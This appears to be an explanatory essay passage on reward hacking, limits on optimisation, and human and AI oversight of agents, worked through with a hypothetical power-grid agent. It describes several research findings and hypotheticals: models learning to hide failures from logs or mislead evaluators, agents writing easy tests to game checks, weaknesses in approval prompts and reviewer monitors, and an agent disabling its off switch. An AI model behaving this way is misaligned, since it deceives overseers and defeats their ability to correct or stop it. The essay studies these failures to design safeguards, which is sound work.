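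### Four kinds of restraint

Early stopping ends training, or a search, before the score reaches its maximum. In best-of-n search, the system draws n options from the trusted policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so a small n stops the search early. With n = 5, the grid agent nearly always finds a repair and loosens the threshold in 0.5% of cases, for an average value of 5.3. With n = 1,000, it loosens the threshold in 63% of cases.

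A designer can instead penalise departures from the trusted policy. KL regularisation, the standard method for language models, has the agent maximise

(expected score) − β × KL(agent's policy ‖ trusted policy)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the formula that defined optimisation pressure at the start, with β equal to 1/λ. Its solution multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each action by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the grid agent, that gives:

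| Penalty β | Leave alone | Repair | Loosen | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 87.5% | 0.7% | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 89.9% | 9.8% | 6.4 | −4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 9.4 | −84.8 |

The penalty helps only because the engineers rarely loosen thresholds. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if the trusted policy chooses two actions equally often, the agent's preference between them depends only on the proxy. If the engineers had loosened thresholds as often as they repaired lines, the agent would loosen them nearly four times as often as it made repairs, even at a β of 3.

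Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another design, the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the trusted policy's actions by score, keeps the top share q, and picks at random from that share. With q = 0.1, the top tenth of the engineers' actions contains 9.9 percentage points of repairing the line and 0.1 of loosening the threshold. The agent therefore repairs the line 99% of the time and loosens the threshold 1%, for an average value of 4.9.

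This design comes with a guarantee. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted policy

If loosening a threshold causes 1 unit of harm and nothing else causes any, the engineers cause an expected 0.001 units of harm per decision, and the quantiliser causes at most 0.01. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

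The guarantee weakens if the agent quantilises each step of a plan separately. Suppose a disaster requires three independent steps, each of which the engineers take once in a thousand cases. With q = 0.1, each step can become 10 times as likely, so the disaster can become 1,000 times as likely. If the agent quantilises over whole plans, the disaster can become at most 10 times as likely.

A satisficer accepts any action that scores above a target. With a target of 5 prevented outages, both loosening the threshold and repairing qualify, so its safety depends on how it chooses between them. If it samples actions according to the engineers' habits, it loosens the threshold in 0.2% of cases, but if it chooses between the two with equal probability, it does so half the time. With a target of 8, only loosening qualifies. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*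 (2024) proposes an agent that meets several targets on average. Even a modest target can lead to drastic behaviour if the agent maximises its probability of reaching it.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how the real good changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

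The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At 16 nats, or about 24 million answers, the gain falls back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

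Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method can be wrong for another.

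The gold model stood in for human raters, so the curves don't measure the gap between what raters approve of and what people want. Gao and colleagues note that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating the results to systems that can.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in training methods that use human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It also found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

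Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data cover at most 2M answers, so they can't help anyone pick out an answer better than the best of those. If p is 1%, then 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 8.7 nats, and ten times as many support about 11. The tenfold increase in data raises the highest possible gain by only about 12%.

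Aouad and colleagues ran experiments using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose roughly with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts, though for the smallest proxy ln M fitted about as well. They have yet to test the result with human preferences or a fully trained policy.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a flawed reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose, although the reported divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats. Training software often reports this figure per token (a word or part of a word). If it did so here, the divergence over a 300-token answer would have been about 2 nats, so anyone who sets a KL budget needs to know whether it is measured per token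 or per answer.

### When a limit protects the good

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with the good under that behaviour. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that a trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the trusted policy.

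This definition leads to a guarantee. If gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between policies. To calculate it, one divides each outcome's probability under the new policy by its probability under the trusted one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages under the trusted policy. The formula holds because the part of the proxy unrelated to the good can contribute at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy's gain, so the good must account for the rest.

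Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. A quantiliser that keeps the top 20% gains 1.4 standard deviations on the proxy and at least 0.59 on the true reward. If it keeps only the top 1%, it gains 2.7 on the proxy, but the formula no longer guarantees any true gain.

A designer still has to estimate r, and rare disasters make that difficult. For the engineers' decisions, the correlation between outages prevented and true value is about 0.62. But a utility that examines 200 past decisions has an 82% chance of finding no loosened threshold among them. If it finds none, it will calculate a correlation of exactly 1 and conclude from the formula that no restraint is necessary.

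Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that designers should compare policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, and not just the actions the policies choose. Suppose the grid agent makes one decision an hour, loosens a threshold in the first hour of the year, and behaves like the engineers from then on. The KL divergence between its actions and theirs averages less than 0.001 nats per decision, but the grid spends almost the whole year in a state that the engineers would rarely have allowed.

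They tested both approaches in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model. Penalties based on occupancy measures gave higher true reward in all four, and χ² was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. Penalties based on actions were hard to tune in some environments.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

KL regularisation can fail at any strength, because the penalty for making a very rare action somewhat less rare is small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as the true good plus an error and ask how common very large errors are under the trusted policy. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

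Suppose the agent copies the trusted policy, except that with probability 10/t it takes an action whose error exceeds t. These rare actions add at least 10 points to its average score. The trusted policy itself takes such actions with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case below and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Error exceeds | How often the agent chooses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
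|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent can earn its 10 points with almost no KL divergence by making its errors larger and rarer. Its behaviour is otherwise unchanged, so the good stays about the same, or falls if the rare actions are harmful. With the light tail, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least about 6.7 nats to reach an average error of 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed error, some policy earns an arbitrarily high score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

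They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the good, and the good has no upper limit, the good grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty, so strong optimisation would be fine. The theorems leave a large gap between the two cases, because a light-tailed error can still depend on the good. The grid agent's error is bounded, but it is largest for the most harmful action, so the agent still needs a limit.

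The theorem proves that bad policies exist but leaves open whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. They warn that rewards in other settings may be heavy-tailed, since many real-world quantities are.

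Capping the score removes the heavy tail. A quantiliser also helps, because it limits how much more likely each action can become. In the table's last row, the agent makes an error 100,000 times as likely as before, while a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could make it at most 10 times as likely. The χ² divergence is also stricter than KL. It stays at about 100 in all three heavy-tailed rows, though it too can shrink towards zero if the tail is even heavier. Satisficing offers less protection. Kwa and colleagues prove, under somewhat stronger assumptions about the heavy tail, that if an agent picks at random among acceptable options, raising its target eventually brings the expected good back to where it started.

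#### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues' information bound suggests that a safe objective for a very capable agent may be impractically long, but they also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law (Theorem 3). Given any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a pressure λ above zero at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

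The proof uses a proxy that combines a small amount of the true reward with independent noise. At λ = 0, the agent chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. A slight increase in λ shifts it towards policies that score higher on the proxy. These policies are slightly better on average, because the noise doesn't systematically raise the score of any policy. The value therefore rises at first, in proportion to how much the policies differ in true value.

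The theorem doesn't show how to find a good λ or how large the gain will be. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer's actual proxy may have errors that are not independent of the good. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through two cases in a small model where the trusted policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates bad outputs that the trusted policy rarely produces, the true reward rises to about 0.67 as optimization pressure increases, then falls to 0.40. When the proxy overrates an output that the trusted policy often produces, even a tightly limited search can reduce the true reward to 0.04, because staying close to the trusted policy doesn't rule out that output.

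### Choosing where to stop

If people can measure the good occasionally, they can estimate how much optimisation it takes to reach its peak. Suppose a utility uses best-of-n and has inspectors assess the grid's true condition after 0.25 nats of optimisation and again after 1 nat. If the gains are 0.4375 and 0.75, the formula from Gao and colleagues puts the peak at 4 nats. But if the inspectors' second figure is 0.05 too low or too high, the estimated peak moves to about 2.3 or 10 nats. The utility can use the estimate to decide when to inspect again, but it still needs the inspections.

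Regular checks also help during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares a proxy to prices that a firm can exploit, and uses "rent" to mean the part of the proxy score that the gold score does not support. Its experiments measured the gold score on 10% of training samples, and it concludes that frequent audits curb the rent. On the grid, the inspectors would do the auditing, and they would need to choose the lines themselves.

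A quantiliser's designer faces the same problem when choosing q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how such an agent could set its own threshold as it learns. If the designer can state the largest acceptable expected cost and estimate the trusted policy's expected cost, the guarantee gives a minimum for q. For example, if the limit is 0.005 and the trusted policy's expected cost is 0.001, q should be at least 0.2.

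When nobody can measure the good, a designer can still follow Neth's proposal to stop optimising a proxy once things seem to get worse. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the proxy may do harm from the start. Neth adds that organisations may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a proxy even after people notice that it is failing. The proposal also assumes that the system won't resist being stopped, which the next section discusses.

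For rare disasters, the signal can come too late. If looser thresholds create a 5% yearly chance of a blackout, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one. The utility could instead watch line temperatures, which rise long before anything fails. It could also loosen the thresholds in only half its districts. A hot summer would affect both halves, so the difference between them would show the agent's effect. Where a single failure would be intolerable, setting a small limit in advance and relaxing it only after an inspection is safer than waiting for signs of trouble.

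### What restraint costs

Restraint also prevents some good actions. At a β of 3, the grid agent leaves 12% of troubled lines alone when it should repair them. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) notes that in training image generators, a KL penalty can slow improvement in both the proxy and true performance. A quantiliser can choose only actions that the trusted policy sometimes takes, so it won't discover a better way to protect the lines if no engineer has ever thought of one.

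*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that making agents optimise less strongly would not improve safety enough to justify restricting all their planning. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead agents are rewarded for planning during training, which removes the incentive for elaborate long-term schemes but leaves short-term performance intact. It cites experiments in which this method, combined with approval of each step, prevented language-model agents from carrying out multi-step reward hacks.

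The objection is strong for routine work, where mistakes do little harm and people can correct them, but it is weaker for thresholds on a power grid. Raising β from 1 to 3 there prevents about one fewer outage per decision but improves the average true value by 9.

Competition makes that trade harder to accept. A utility that uses a β of 0.5 prevents 9.4 outages per decision, compared with 5.3 for its cautious rival, so until the first blackout its customers have good reason to think it is the better company. Neth expects optimisation pressure on AI systems to grow as developers use more computing power. The limit on optimisation that Maier and colleagues call for would have to apply to all competitors to remove the incentive to optimise harder. A regulator would have to set that limit without knowing where the breaking point is or how much benefit would be lost.

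Finally, the trusted policy may not deserve trust. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a divergence penalty gives near-optimal results only if the reference policy or the proxy is already good enough. If the engineers loosened thresholds in 5% of cases, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could do so half the time. Even a rate of 0.1% is hard to verify, because a utility would need about 3,000 past decisions with no loosened thresholds to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher.

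The engineers' clean safety record may also depend on something the agent doesn't copy. An engineer who loosens a threshold during a storm may stand by to shut the line down by hand. If the agent learns only to loosen the threshold, that record is weak evidence of what will happen when the line overheats.

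## Putting people in the loop

An engineer standing next to a hot line can shut it down even if heat appears in neither the agent's objective nor its world model. People can catch harms that every earlier step missed, if they notice in time. Where the utility places them determines what they see and how their presence affects the agent.

| What the person does | What they see | What the system is rewarded for |
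|---|---|---|
| Rates outcomes during training | Finished work, or the visible part of it | High ratings |
| Approves plans | A description of actions that haven't happened yet | Doing the task, plus getting approval if that counts towards the score |
| Confirms irreversible steps | One action, just before it happens | Doing the task, so a refusal gets in the way |
| Watches the running system and can stop it | Live readings and logs | The original objective, which it usually can't pursue once stopped |

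An engineer who approves a plan can prevent harm, but has only a forecast to go on. If the agent's model leaves out a cascading failure, the plan will too, and the engineer has to think of it without help. An operator watching the live grid has better information but less time. If a line fails ten minutes after its temperature alarm, and the operator needs six minutes to find out which threshold the agent changed, four minutes remain to change it back.

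### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

Many language models learn from human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model stands in for human evaluators. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluators see everything that matters, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption.

They give each course of events a true return, which is its value by the evaluator's own standards, and an apparent return. To get the apparent return, they take every course of events that would have looked the same to the evaluator and average their values, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the same events always look the same, RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest apparent return. The evaluator can make two kinds of error:

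- overestimation error = apparent return − true return, or zero if that is negative
- underestimation error = true return − apparent return, or zero if that is negative

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the truly best policy and looks better. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but is worth less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

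If the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so it must have a higher overestimation error (deceptive inflation), a lower underestimation error (overjustification), or both.

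In their main example, an assistant installs two pieces of software while the evaluator reads a log. The first installation always succeeds and is worth 1. The second is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also work in a way that keeps a failure out of the log, which makes the failure worse by a further r. When the log shows only the first installation, the evaluator thinks there is a probability q that the assistant hid a failure. Otherwise, they assume it stopped after the first installation. The apparent return of a hidden failure is therefore

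q × (1 − 5 − r) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q × (5 + r)

An openly reported failure has a return of −4. Hiding it looks better whenever 1 − q × (5 + r) is greater than −4, which means whenever

q < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the limit is about 83%. Even an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not will reward the assistant for hiding one. Suppose q is 50% and the second installation succeeds half the time. A hidden failure is really worth −5 but appears to be worth −2, so the overestimation error averages 1.5. An assistant that hides failures appears to earn 4.5 on average but really earns 3, while one that reports them earns 3.5.

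Extreme suspicion causes the opposite problem. If the second installation has only a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after the first, which gives a return of 1. But when q is 90%, stopping looks so much like hiding a failure that its apparent return is −4.4. Training then favours attempting the second installation openly, for an average return of −2.5, because this shows that the assistant is hiding nothing.

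The training algorithm can try to account for what evaluators don't see. In simulations with artificial evaluators, this produced the truly best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF didn't, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The approach requires knowing what evaluators believe about the things they can't see, and even then, some feedback isn't enough to determine the right answer. A utility would often do better to show its evaluators more, for example by sending them inspection reports along with the outage count.

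### More convincing wrong answers

Ratings can mislead even when evaluators have everything they need to find a mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The reward for answers came from models trained on human judgements, and the reward for programs imitated evaluators' simple checks. Then 35 people judged answers, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each program. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

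The evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the models had barely become more accurate:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
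| Programs, imitated checks | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions and problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which ones they got wrong can't explain the rise. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but training favoured outputs whose faults people were less likely to notice. A probe that could almost perfectly detect a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

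These were small models even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Data from 2026 on people who supervise working agents suggest that human attention is a serious weakness even when the system was not trained on human approval.

### More actions than anyone can read

Suppose the grid agent takes 1,000 actions a day and an engineer spends 30 seconds reviewing each. The review takes eight hours and twenty minutes without a break. If the engineer catches 90% of the faults they can see, but can see only 40% of the consequences, they catch 36% of all faults. Doubling the review time would require a second engineer and might raise the 90% to 95%, which would bring the total to 38%. Showing the first engineer 80% of the consequences would raise the total to 72%.

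In practice, 90% is generous. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because most commands are safe. So Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

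Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, where people pay less attention as they review more requests. But fatigue can't explain all the misses, since even fresh testers missed about five in six. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system without checking it, may explain some of the rest. The testers also had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own project, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product.

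Other researchers found similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

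*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A utility that takes a year of approvals as a sign that its agent has earned more freedom could therefore be mistaken, and so could an agent that learns people's preferences from their approvals. To check how closely its engineers read proposals, the utility could occasionally slip a harmful one into the queue, with no way for it to take effect, and count how many people reject it.

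The form of an approval request matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a comparison of the old and new files. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people are reading the plans. For the grid, an engineer could approve a week's maintenance plan with firm temperature limits, and separate software would then have to make sure the agent stayed within that plan.

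### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Human approval can also replace part of the reward in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows, even if it earned that reward by weakening a later check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to take whichever action has the highest

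(immediate reward) + (approval)

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer thinks about the future, but training doesn't reward the agent for what actually happens there.

Suppose the grid agent writes a safety test today and chooses thresholds tomorrow, and the test determines the score for the thresholds. It can write an easy test or a thorough one. The engineer who reviews the test can't tell the difference and gives either one 0.6. The thresholds then score 1.0 on the easy test or 0.6 on the thorough one. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.6 for the easy test and 1.2 for the thorough one, so the agent learns to write easy tests. With MONA, writing either test earns only the engineer's 0.6, so the agent has no incentive to write the easy one, even though the engineer can't tell the tests apart. If the engineer likes the thorough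 test even slightly better, the agent learns to write that.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making an action sound better than it is.

MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led to high scores, but the programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. MONA led to lower scores but better programs. In the second, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. Ordinary training led it to use the applicants' nationality despite a monitor that penalised any mention of it, and MONA didn't. The third was a small gridworld where the agent could interfere with a camera. It was more likely to do so when it was trained to maximise reward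 over more future steps.

The hacking returned when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and the outcome determined the approval for the first step. The agent learned to exploit the copy. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer before its results are known. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to show evaluators more of the outcome. A utility could use inspection reports to teach its engineers which kinds of plan tend to go wrong, but not to score the actions inspected. This might bring back some of the old incentive, but in a much weaker form.

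MONA doesn't help if a single action looks good but is bad. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for people to judge, but large enough that their purpose is still clear. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those could do only limited harm. The case for it is stronger for an agent that controls a region's power supply, since a brilliant plan might prevent a few outages, while a misjudged one could cause a blackout.

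### AI systems as reviewers

Another AI system can do much of the reading. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or outside the area the user is working in. In Anthropic's experiment, it caught 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of those it would have allowed. Adding an inattentive person who could also block commands would therefore have made almost no difference, bringing the total stopped to 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%.

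Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

The reviewing model did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, which would include a power grid.

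It could still make careful review possible. Suppose 5 of the grid agent's 1,000 daily actions are dangerous. A model with these error rates would refer about four dangerous actions and four safe ones to an engineer, who could spend an hour on each. Knowing that about half were dangerous, instead of one in 200, should make it easier for the engineer to stay alert. About one dangerous action a day would still get through, so the utility would need other safeguards too.

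The reviewer's independence matters as much as its accuracy. Anthropic's model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. This design is a sensible response to results like those of Wen and colleagues, but it doesn't help when the agent and the reviewer have the same gap in their knowledge. If both learned from records in which hot lines never fail, both may rate the new thresholds as safe.

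In debate, another form of assistance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. This is meant to help because checking a specific objection should be easier than finding it. For example, the system arguing against looser thresholds could name the line that would overheat, and the engineer would have to examine only that line. But debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Wen and colleagues found that training can make a wrong answer more persuasive when nobody argues against it, but they did not test how much an opponent would help.

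### Asking before irreversible steps

People have limited attention, so they should focus it where a mistake would be permanent. Many coding agents therefore work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report by Anthropic that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but adds that the protection depends on someone setting the sandbox's boundary correctly.

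An agent also needs a rule for what to do after a reviewer blocks an action. In auto mode, Claude first looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to go back to the user. This stops it from trying variations until the reviewer makes a mistake.

On a power grid, it is hard to say which steps are irreversible. An engineer can restore an old threshold in seconds, but replacing a transformer that burned out in the meantime may take months. If a rule classified changes by the command alone, this one would count as reversible. Classifying them by their effects requires a world model that includes the transformer burning out, so a gap in the model would make both the plan and the check fail. It is safer to require human confirmation for every change to protective equipment, whatever the agent predicts. The rule should also count small changes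 together, as with an impact penalty.

### Whether the system lets people stop it

All of these checks work only if the system leaves them in place. A grid agent can't prevent outages while it is switched off, so it may have a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason.

In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know U, the value to that person of a certain action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. These are the results:

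| Robot's choice | If the person would allow the action | If the person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Compared with acting, waiting spares the robot the bad cases. Compared with switching itself off, waiting lets it keep the good ones. Its advantage over the better of those two options is

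the smaller of P(U > 0) × (average gain) and P(U < 0) × (average loss)

The robot's gain from deferring to the person is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is fairly sure that the action is good.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives numbers for Russell's example of an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking immediately is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that the user will agree, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better.

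People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They prove that a robot which is certain of the objective has reason to defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that deferring to an error-prone human is never optimal for a robot with no uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

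Neth adds such errors to the hotel example. If the user's answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε to the more confident assistant, so it stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. By the same calculation, the less confident assistant keeps asking until ε reaches about 31%. This is awkward for assistance games, because a system becomes more confident as it learns what people want, which gives it less reason to defer.

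The two kinds of mistake have different effects. Suppose the user rejects only 13.6% of bad bookings, as Anthropic's testers did, but never rejects a good one. Asking is still worth about 11.1 to the less confident assistant, which is more than 10, so it keeps asking even though the user approves most of the bad bookings. A system can therefore defer to people every time and still get very little protection from their review.

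Neth also argues that an AI system might not value what it could learn by asking. The proof that free information is always worth having assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating also requires too much computation for most real problems, so a sensible agent would allow for errors in its own updating.

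Neth accepts that it can be rational for a system not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken. But whether the system thinks the person is mistaken depends on its initial beliefs about what people want. Getting those beliefs right may be as hard as writing the right objective, which is the problem that uncertainty was supposed to avoid. Another of Russell's examples is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A system would carry out the plan without asking if it were confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers.

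Whether a system defers to a person also depends on what each of them can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a system can always defer if it sees only a garbled version of what the person sees. A grid agent that reads thousands of sensors is in the opposite position, because it sees more than the person does. Giving the person more information doesn't always help, and in one of the paper's examples it makes the system defer less.

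Neth is right that the game provides no guarantee. Its assumptions may also describe current AI poorly, since, as Neth notes, nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. A power company therefore shouldn't rely on its agent to allow a shutdown. The switch should be on separate equipment that the agent can't reach, and using it should hand the grid over to the existing automatic controls, so that operators don't hesitate for fear of causing a blackout.

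## Testing whether the objective still tracks the good

An off switch protects the grid only if the operators know when to use it. They can't rely on the outage count, because it can look excellent until the blackout. They need evidence independent of that count, both before the utility puts the agent in charge and for as long as it stays in charge.

### Holding requirements back

Developers usually test a machine-learning system on examples it hasn't seen. The utility might train its agent on last year's weather and test it on this year's. An agent that loosened every threshold would still pass, because outages would be as rare in the new weather as in the old, and the outage count doesn't measure safety margins.

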